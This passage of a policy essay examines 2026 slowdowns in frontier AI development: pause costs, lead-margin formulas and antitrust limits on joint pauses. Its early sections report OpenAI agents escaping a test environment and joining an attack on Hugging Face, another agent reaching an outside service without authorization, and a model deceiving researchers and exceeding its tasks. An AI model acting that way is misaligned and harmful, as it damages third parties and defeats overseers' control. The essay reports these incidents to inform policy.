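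Government officials also forced companies to hold back. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with US export controls. Officials also made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Both companies kept growing through the summer, though more slowly by its end. A few weeks without the newest product evidently didn't destroy either business, but neither company had to fear that its main rival would be outside the same officials' authority.

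### OpenAI's slowdown, July to November 2026

OpenAI went further than either of these release delays by also stopping some of its training after a security failure. In July, thousands of its AI agents got out of a test environment, and hundreds took part in an attack on another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI discovered this on 20 July and shut the agents down, according to Kahn (2026) in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*.

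OpenAI first stopped research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use internet-connected tools. It then paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, on the latest models it planned to release. That pause lasted two weeks, and OpenAI revealed it only on 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). By then most of the pause was over, but OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold.

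OpenAI had already raised a second concern on 7 August, when it said that it couldn't rule out a "Critical" rating for Astra, a model it was preparing to release. This triggered the promise in its Preparedness Framework to halt development until safeguards were ready. OpenAI applied the promise task by task, allowing Astra training that met new security requirements to continue while a significant number of other tasks waited.

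In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI confirmed the "Critical" rating on 1 September and judged the new safeguards good enough for release. The company had restarted its largest training run four days earlier. GPT-6 Astra went on sale in the first days of September, but only a small group of testers got access to its most advanced hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

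On 20 September another agent in training got unauthorized access to an outside service. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models and using them internally, and said on 25 September that they would stay off until it had strengthened its systems. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reported that it resumed on 1 October. Unlike the summer halt, this one covered the company's own use of the models as well as their training, but it lasted less than two weeks.

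ChatGPT and the service for developers kept running throughout, according to the Chinese newspaper 北京商报 (*OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练*, 2026). OpenAI abandoned the training run that had produced the agent and planned to start a new one with more alignment work. It also released two other models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, in the same week that it announced the halt (Gangwar, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, 2026).

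Three days after announcing the halt, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model was better at working without help, but in tests it tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

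| When | What OpenAI stopped | For how long | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 20 July | Research runs in which advanced models could execute code or reach the internet | Some resumed quickly, others took weeks | ChatGPT and sales to developers |
| Late July to August | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks | Smaller-scale training afterwards |
| Until 28 August | The largest planned training run | At most 39 days after the July discovery | Smaller runs and safety tests |
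| August to early September | Release of GPT-6 Astra | Several weeks | Sales of older models |
| Late September | Training, evaluation and internal use of the most capable models | 6 to 11 days | ChatGPT and sales to developers, and the launch of Sol and Luna |
| From 28 September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Permanently | Sales of GPT-6 Astra, then of GPT-6.2 Astra |

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) described the summer pause as the first time OpenAI had stopped parts of its development over safety concerns. The security failure contributed more to the pause than the written promise did. OpenAI began stopping work before it reached any finding about Astra, and the July attack would have been a reason to stop even without a policy. OpenAI is now rewriting the framework, so nobody knows whether the next model with a "Critical" rating will be subject to the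 same rule.

### What the slowdown cost OpenAI

OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays" to frontier research. It didn't say how large these were, but it did report that monitoring its models for dangerous behaviour takes about 20% as much compute as the activity being monitored. A company with a fixed number of chips could therefore do only about 83% as much work with monitoring as without it. If all research slowed by that much and rivals kept their pace, a three-month lead would disappear in 18 months. Most research isn't monitored in this way, so the effect on OpenAI's speed is probably smaller.

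Deutscher (2026), in *Cybersecurity concerns prompt OpenAI to pause some AI training runs*, suggested that the extra hardware might eventually force OpenAI to raise prices, which would be difficult when competing with rivals that monitor less. The hardware cost also continues after a pause ends, and in the long run it could matter more to OpenAI than the few weeks of lost training.

The pauses probably set OpenAI back very little. The two training halts lasted 20 to 25 days in total. Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index usually rise 14 points a year, so a complete stop of that length would set a company back less than one point. Even a complete stop of 39 days, the time the largest run may have waited, would set it back only 1.5 points. The uncertainty in each company's score is several times larger, so outsiders couldn't detect the effect.

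OpenAI lost ground in 2026. It was two to three months ahead of Google and Anthropic in Epoch AI's April scores, but slightly behind Anthropic on Artificial Analysis' index in October. Halting training for less than a month can't explain a change of that size by itself. Anthropic's progress and the decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra also contributed, and the two indexes use different tests.

The cost of shelving GPT-6.1 Astra depends on how many customers it would have attracted. OpenAI's revenue was about $4.2 billion a month in the autumn. If the model had raised sales by 5%, each month without it would have cost the company about $210 million in revenue, or less than 2% of its operating loss in the third quarter. The cost could be higher if a late model disappointed customers, or if one released early deceived them.

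OpenAI was also short of chips, so it could hardly have sold much more of an even better model in September. That month it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan because Astra was using so much capacity, according to Siddiqui (2026), *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. Investors were harder to please in the autumn, mostly because of heavy losses and weak sales, as discussed earlier.

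In November, OpenAI acknowledged in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements were slowing releases. At the end of that month, it said that halting training and evaluation put it at a competitive disadvantage, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). OpenAI had an interest in saying so, because it was asking rivals to accept the same limits, but the claim is plausible.

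Carrying on would have been expensive too. KSL reported that OpenAI has had to tell more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, and that some of the affected websites belonged to governments. Another large attack could have brought lawsuits, lost customers and strict new rules. Even a company that cares only about money may therefore want to pause after a serious incident, but it would have much less reason to pause over a danger that had not yet hurt anyone.

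### Calls to slow down together

The petition "Pacing the Frontier", which more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed, appeared on 28 July, while OpenAI was still dealing with the incident. It said that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the US government to help develop those tools, particularly for when AI systems design their own successors.

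The statement didn't ask any company to slow down at the time. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Nolan that many signatories don't want a pause but want the option of one later. Some signatories could order a pause themselves. Amodei signed, as did several other Anthropic co-founders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao.

These leaders accepted that competition prevents any company from slowing down alone, yet OpenAI stopped some of its training alone at almost the same time. Both can be true if a company can withstand a two-week stop but not a six-month one. Rivals also can't check whether a company has really stopped, a problem that money doesn't solve. A company could announce a halt and carry on in secret, which is why experts told Nolan that a slowdown would need neutral verification.

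Anthropic had asked for something similar on 4 June, when it became the first frontier company to call explicitly for a way to coordinate a pause worldwide, Axios reported. In September Amodei publicly favoured a moderate slowdown, and Altman agreed with him, according to 北京商报. Altman had already raised the idea of a joint voluntary pause at a staff meeting. On 30 November he and Brockman proposed shared standards in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* and called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Companies would have to show that their safeguards worked before passing each limit, but the proposal did not specify the first limit.

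Critics have long suspected that such calls serve the companies that make them. In October 2025, David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to get rules that would favour it. A month later, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, warned that frightening studies could lead governments to regulate open-weight models out of existence. Siddiqui was similarly sceptical of OpenAI's talk of a pause, which came just as the company was running out of capacity.

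A joint slowdown could be profitable for AI companies. If every company trained less, each would save billions of dollars without falling behind, and the leading companies would keep their lead. Prices would probably fall more slowly, because no company would be releasing better models to undercut the old ones. When competitors in other industries agree to hold back new products, regulators treat them as a cartel, and a private agreement between AI companies could break US antitrust law for the same reason. That is one argument for letting a government set the terms of a slowdown.

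But a slowdown would also hurt Anthropic, because its business plan depends on AI systems that build better AI systems, and its founders' wealth depends on the share price. A commercial motive also doesn't make the danger less real. In Gan's model, a rule that applies to every company cuts the risk of catastrophe and protects every company's profits.

A call for a global agreement is weak evidence of whether a company is sincere, because the company gives up nothing until governments act. Support for a particular law with inspections and penalties would be better evidence. OpenAI helped to write the July statement, but it has opposed state proposals for outside audits, which is evidence against its sincerity.

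### Whether a leader can pause

OpenAI's pauses over the summer disprove the strongest version of the claim that competition makes a pause impossible. The company halted some of its most important training twice in three months, even though it was losing billions of dollars a quarter, needed new investors and had a rival within a few months of it. Its board, staff and investors didn't force it to resume, and its customers kept buying.

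OpenAI's pause is consistent with the claim that competition prevents a long pause. OpenAI stopped to repair specific weaknesses after its agents had already caused harm, and it restarted as soon as it judged the repairs good enough. It did not give up a lead to solve alignment. Axios wrote of the two leading companies in August that "neither is stopping".

Anthropic didn't follow when OpenAI paused. Days before the August announcement, it had published a 186-page report and argued that the safeguards described there made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary. Beijing Business Today (北京商报) reported, without giving a source, that Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work and stopped non-essential training after incidents of its own. Anthropic continued to release stronger models. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader has good reason to slow down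 only if it expects its rival to do the same. OpenAI had little evidence in 2026 that a rival would.

The pauses may have been short because the work was finished. OpenAI added protections in August, and in September its monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes of the agent's escape. The September incident was much less serious than the one in July. But it came only 23 days after OpenAI restarted its largest training run, so the August repairs had left an important gap, and Kahn concluded that they were insufficient. Commercial pressure may have shortened the work, or OpenAI may have misjudged it in good faith. In either case, a company has to decide when to resume before it can know whether it has waited long enough.

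Toner, who had praised Anthropic's restraint in 2023, welcomed OpenAI's pause for a related reason. She argued that companies should take enough time to meet a reasonable safety standard instead of choosing a fixed delay. Freedman, the head of Fathom, was less confident about how much time they would take. He told Axios that it would depend on "market pressures" and on how hard it is to check a model's alignment.

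No frontier company has yet kept its training stopped while a rival visibly overtook it, which is when the pressure to resume would be greatest. A leader that paused for all of a three-month lead would stop for about four times as long as OpenAI's two halts combined.

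## The lead-then-slow plan recalculated with these pressures

A leader is unlikely to use up its whole lead on a pause, because it needs some of that lead to keep customers and raise money. The simple formula for the length of a slow period leaves this out. Let m be the margin, in months, that the leader must still have when it returns to full speed:

T = (L − m) ÷ (r − s)

As before, L is the lead, r the rival's speed and s the leader's reduced speed. The inputs in this example are illustrative:

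1. A company that is six months ahead works at half speed, its rival keeps its ordinary pace, and the leader needs no margin. The slow period lasts 6 ÷ 0.5 = 12 months.
2. Some of the leader's researchers join the rival, which becomes 10% faster. The slow period shrinks to 6 ÷ 0.6 = 10 months.
3. The leader also keeps a two-month margin. The slow period shrinks again, to 4 ÷ 0.6 = 6.7 months.

In 6.7 months at half speed, the leader can put about 3.3 months of full effort into safety work, compared with six months in the simple version.

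The margin hurts short leads most. Greenblatt's *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025) sorts plans by how much political will they need. Under Plan C, the leading company spends a lead of two to nine months on preventing misalignment and then quickly hands further work over to AI systems. The table applies the same illustrative inputs to leads in that range.

| Lead | Simple formula | After staff leave | With a two-month margin as well | Safety work in the last case, in months of full effort |
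|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 4 months | 3.3 months | None | None |
| 3 months | 6 months | 5 months | 1.7 months | 0.8 |
| 6 months | 12 months | 10 months | 6.7 months | 3.3 |
| 9 months | 18 months | 15 months | 11.7 months | 5.8 |

A company with a three-month lead, about the longest plausible in late 2026, could work at half speed for about seven weeks, less than a third of the time the simple formula gives.

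The margin is also the hardest input to estimate, and it may be negative. Anthropic added more than $5 billion in quarterly revenue in the summer of 2026 with models that many users disliked, so a company can probably fall slightly behind and still pay its bills. If a leader with a three-month lead could fall a month behind and stay in business, m would be −1 and the slow period would last 6.7 months. But for the last 1.7 of those months, the most capable model would belong to a rival that hadn't slowed down, so the safety plan can fail while the business is still viable.

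Cash sets a separate limit. The slow period also ends after this many months:

(reserves − the balance the company must keep) ÷ monthly shortfall

This limit hardly matters for Anthropic, whose reserves would last for years even if its revenue stopped growing. OpenAI has less room. With flat revenue and its planned spending, its $130 billion would shrink by about $7.9 billion a month and run out after 16 months. If it insisted on keeping enough cash to cover a year's shortfall, it would have to end the slowdown after 4.4 months, before it had used the 6.7 months in the example with a six-month lead.

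In its latest delay, in November 2026, Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A complete stop of six weeks, with a rival working 10% faster than usual, would use up about half of a three-month lead. Anthropic's delay probably used up less because it covered only pretraining.

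Amodei says Anthropic's delay, unlike OpenAI's halts, didn't follow a security incident. The company used the time to move staff to security and monitoring and to fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). So a company under all four pressures can voluntarily slow down for about as long as the recalculated formula allows.

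### Which pressures affect which kind of pause

The next table assumes that one company slows down alone for a few months and speeds up again before a rival passes it. It also assumes that any chips and staff the company moves to safety work come from research, not from serving customers. The ratings are judgments based on the evidence in earlier sections.

| Pressure | Training halt | Release delay | Limit on internal use | Moving compute and staff to safety |
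|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute bills | Reversed during a chip shortage: freed chips can serve customers | Strong: the company has paid for the training and earns nothing from it | Weak: bills stay the same and sales suffer only later | Weak: bills stay the same and sales suffer only later |
| Investors | Strong: future growth becomes less certain | Weak: Anthropic warned buyers about delays, and the product still exists | Strong: it conflicts with the plan to have AI build better AI | Weak: a modest transfer changes growth forecasts little |
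| Researchers | Strong: those who improve models lose their main work | Weak: research continues, though some product staff may leave | Weak: work slows but continues | Reversed: safety researchers get the chips and time they have asked for |
| Customers | Weak: no rival has a better model yet | Strong: those who choose a rival may stay there | Weak: they notice only when later products are late | Weak: the service they use doesn't change |

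This table lists no strong pressure against moving compute and staff, so that is probably the easiest first step for a cautious company. If a training halt lasted until demand slowed, compute bills would become a reason to resume.

Anthropic's newest limit on internal use suggests how strong pressure from investors and rivals can be. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company won't use it for research that makes future models more capable. Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days. The Straits Times linked the difference to investor pressure on AI companies and the race with rivals.

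How much progress such a wait loses depends on how much better the new model is at research than the old one, which Anthropic can still use. If the new model would make research 20% faster, a 14-day wait loses 2.8 days of progress and a 90-day wait loses 18. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found the 14 days so inadequate that he was nearly speechless. Even over six generations of models, the number he assumed for the sake of argument, the waits would add up to only 84 days. But safety researchers can use the new model immediately, so they get a two-week head start each time.

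### What the published plans include

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and colleagues account for the rival's speed but not for revenue, investors or customers. The later roadmap for a responsible leader also leaves out money.

The companies have considered money more directly. OpenAI's former cap on shareholders' returns addressed the pressure from investors, and Anthropic's 2023 promise to keep its finances ready for a pause amounts to the cash limit above. Anthropic's 2026 policy comes closest to including a margin, since it lets the company resume development once its lead is no longer "significant", but it doesn't specify the margin in months.

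In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes recruiting as a reason for caution, because many of Anthropic's recruits joined over some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, suspects that some candidates praise a practice to fit in at Anthropic. It's also easier to attract people with careful testing than with a long training halt, so this recruiting benefit may offset only part of the loss of capability researchers.

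Neither the companies nor the *AI 2027* team has published a version of the plan that includes all four pressures. The most important omission is customer switching, because it largely determines the margin.

### Contracts, pay and votes

A frontier company could ask its suppliers for the right to leave or postpone a compute contract during a safety pause. SpaceX already lets Anthropic leave on 90 days' notice, and Broadcom accepts interest-bearing notes instead of cash for chip rent. At Broadcom's 9% rate, postponing $10 billion of payments for a year would cost $900 million in interest. A company with Anthropic's reserves could afford that, but the supplier would still have to pay for its buildings and chips, so it would probably charge more for this flexibility. Flexible capacity is already expensive, as Anthropic's short-term contracts in the third quarter of 2026 showed.

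A supplier would also worry that a customer with weak sales could falsely claim to be pausing for safety. The contract could require an outside evaluator to confirm the danger. Anthropic has begun giving outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, which would make this check easier to arrange.

Longer customer contracts would protect revenue rather than reduce bills. Suppose Anthropic put half of its $67.8 billion in annual revenue under the multi-year minimums it is already trying to sell, at a 15% discount. The discount would cost $5.1 billion a year. If a pause later drove away a fifth of all uncommitted business for a year, the contracts would save $6.8 billion. The discount would pay for itself only if a loss that large happened in at least three years out of four. That is too expensive as insurance against a pause alone, though Anthropic may want the contracts for other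 reasons. Such contracts also give every company more reason to release models early.

Protecting researchers' pay is much cheaper. A company could keep shares vesting during a pause and promise to make up any fall in their value. In the earlier example, a three-month delay alone cost a researcher with $4 million in unvested shares about $95,000. Making up that loss for 2,000 such researchers would cost $190 million. If the company permanently lost a fifth of its future sales, it would cost $1.6 billion. Google's faster vesting for top researchers is a related measure.

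Pay doesn't help keep researchers who mainly want to do the work. The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026) names Jerry Tworek, a vice-president of research, among those who left over OpenAI's shift towards ChatGPT. A company that slows down might keep more of these researchers by setting a date when they will get their chips back.

Founders can also protect themselves from shareholders by keeping most of the votes, as Anthropic's founders did. They have needed it. Axios reported in *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) that some investors wanted Amodei to talk less about AI's dangers, while another thought the warnings were credible. The arrangement costs the company little money, but it protects founders who want to race just as well as those who want to slow down.

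Voting control also doesn't explain why the wait was 14 days rather than 60. Shareholders couldn't have outvoted Amodei and his co-founders if they had chosen the longer wait, so the remaining pressure must have come from elsewhere, such as competition, the share price or their own doubts about waiting. Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on 30 November, when Amodei announced the wait and the training delay, so the share price was not an obvious obstacle that day. One morning's trading is weak evidence, though, especially for a share that had fallen below its offer price the week before.

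### Slowing down together

If rivals slow down at the same time, r falls in the formula, and customers and researchers have nowhere better to go. With a six-month lead and a two-month margin, a leader can stay at half speed for 6.7 months if its rival works at a speed of 1.1, but for 16 months if the rival slows to 0.75. If the rival also slows to half speed, the gap stays the same, and that rival no longer limits how long the leader can stay slow.

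The limit then depends on how far behind the nearest company outside the agreement is. According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), Amodei wrote that democratic countries can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian ones, chiefly China. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, which would allow 14 months at half speed before the lead was gone. But the best Chinese open-weight model was only 93 days behind in early December 2026, which would allow about six months at half speed.

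In the September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed a joint slowdown in three steps. First, each company would admit outside evaluators who can check its promises. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, governments would seek agreement with authoritarian countries. Amodei argued that coordination would let companies take time for safety work without losing their commercial advantage.

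This is probably right about customers and staff, but a joint slowdown wouldn't cancel anyone's compute contracts. It might also hurt many more investors than a pause at one company. Roughly 40% of the US stock market is tied to expectations about AI, according to Axios, so even a fund that owns shares in every AI company could lose money.

Within nine hours of Amodei's essay, Musk, Altman and Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis had endorsed it. David Sacks, the former Trump adviser, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, the proposal was only a bid to capture regulators or influence the election.

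### Why rivals can't simply agree

The companies face a legal risk if they agree to pause together. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing the benefits to competition against the harms, but they condemn a few kinds automatically, including agreements to limit output. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that a joint pause could fall into this group, because the companies would be agreeing to stop developing and selling products.

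Felstead applies the law to a scheme that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed for coordinating pauses:

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on it.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause work on similar models.
4. Researchers investigate the danger and reduce it.
5. Work resumes once the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

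The legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit. It is low if each decides alone whether to pause, because there is no agreement, and highest if they sign a formal contract with each other. Felstead considers it safer for each company to sign a separate contract with a shared auditor, but even then one company's failed test would reduce another's output. The features that make a pause reliable, such as notifying rivals, checking compliance and punishing companies that cheat, are also evidence of an agreement.

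A safety motive may not protect a company from antitrust liability. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public, and the Supreme Court rejected that defence. A court might be more sympathetic to a pause that prevents a catastrophe, but a company that tested this would risk years of litigation and triple damages.

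A lawsuit is already testing this antitrust risk. On 18 September 2026 four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow the improvement of their products. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs rely on public statements and press reports, not leaked documents. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and Altman's reply as acceptance. Amodei had written that some safety talks would need an antitrust waiver. Two days later Altman said OpenAI wouldn't wait for one, and the company then confirmed that it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs don't claim that the safety concerns are fake, and according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they don't object to the companies asking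 the government for regulation.

Federal officials have offered little reassurance. In April the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, Omeed Assefi, said he wanted America to be an AI giant but also wanted companies to obey the law on sharing information and collaborating, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). The government withdrew its 2000 general guidelines on collaboration between competitors and in February 2026 asked for comments on whether to replace them, as a Mercatus Center submission explains.

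Lawyers and economists have suggested several remedies:

| Remedy | How it would help | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| A business review letter | The Justice Department says whether it intends to challenge a specific plan | It can take months and doesn't rule out later action |
| New guidelines | Companies learn which kinds of safety agreement are likely to be lawful | They may be too general for a particular pause |
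| A limited exemption | Congress protects certain safety agreements from antitrust claims | Companies could use it as cover for ordinary collusion |
| A law that requires a pause | Companies obey a rule instead of making an agreement | Congress has to pass it and choose the thresholds |

Just Security describes review letters as often too slow for urgent problems, though ProMarket points out that the Justice Department issued several quickly during the COVID-19 pandemic so that medical suppliers could cooperate on protective equipment. Lawfare has published a proposal to model an exemption on the existing one for sharing information about cyberattacks. But that precedent fits a joint pause poorly, because sharing a warning restricts competition much less than stopping production does.

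Antitrust exemptions have many opponents. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who responded opposed a formal exemption, though many wanted official guidance. One noted that industries have a long history of using safety to justify standards that restrict competition. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the companies' request for an exemption "a ruse". Felstead thinks the cleanest solution is a law requiring developers to stop at set capability thresholds, but in June he thought it the least likely in the near term. Until Congress acts, the slowdown with the least legal risk is one that a company chooses alone, which leaves it exposed to every pressure in the table above.

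### Racing to automate AI research first

A company that wants to keep racing can argue that these pressures are temporary. Signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" wrote that the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, according to Notebookcheck. The first company to do so could escape ordinary commercial limits, because its AI systems would replace departing researchers, build products that no customer would want to leave, and earn enough to pay for its chips.

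Suppose a leader with a three-month lead doubles its research speed for six months while its rival stays at ordinary speed. Its lead grows to nine months. If departures no longer speed up the rival and the leader needs no margin, then by the formula it can work at half its original speed for 18 months, compared with 1.7 months before. On this view, a leader that slows down early gives up its best chance to slow down properly later.

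The speed in this example is realistic. The evaluation group METR found in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, The Straits Times reported. But there is little sign that only one company has this advantage. Amodei wrote in September that AI was starting to improve itself across the industry. If the rival also doubles its speed, the lead doesn't grow while both race. Once the leader slows to half its original speed, the rival catches up by 1.5 months every month, so a three-month lead shrinks to the two-month margin in about three weeks (1 ÷ 1.5 = 0.7 months).

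Trying to build a larger lead can also make rivals faster. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic's race to superintelligence encourages others to race too. If a leader extended its lead from six months to nine but its rival's speed rose from 1.1 to 1.5 in response, the time the leader could spend moving slowly while keeping a two-month margin would grow only from 6.7 months to seven.

Until the company reaches the point where its commercial limits might disappear, it has to pay suppliers, raise money and sell each new model. Each of these gives it a reason to automate research sooner and with fewer checks. Amodei said at the end of November that AI couldn't yet build its successors without human help, but might be able to in the near future. A pause to make that step safer would have to come first, while the company still depended on its customers and investors.

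The case for racing is therefore strong only for a company that automates research well before its rivals and keeps its systems under control. No company had clearly done the first by December 2026. If a leader waits until the commercial limits disappear to decide whether to slow down, AI will already be doing most of its research by then, including much of the research on whether that AI is safe.
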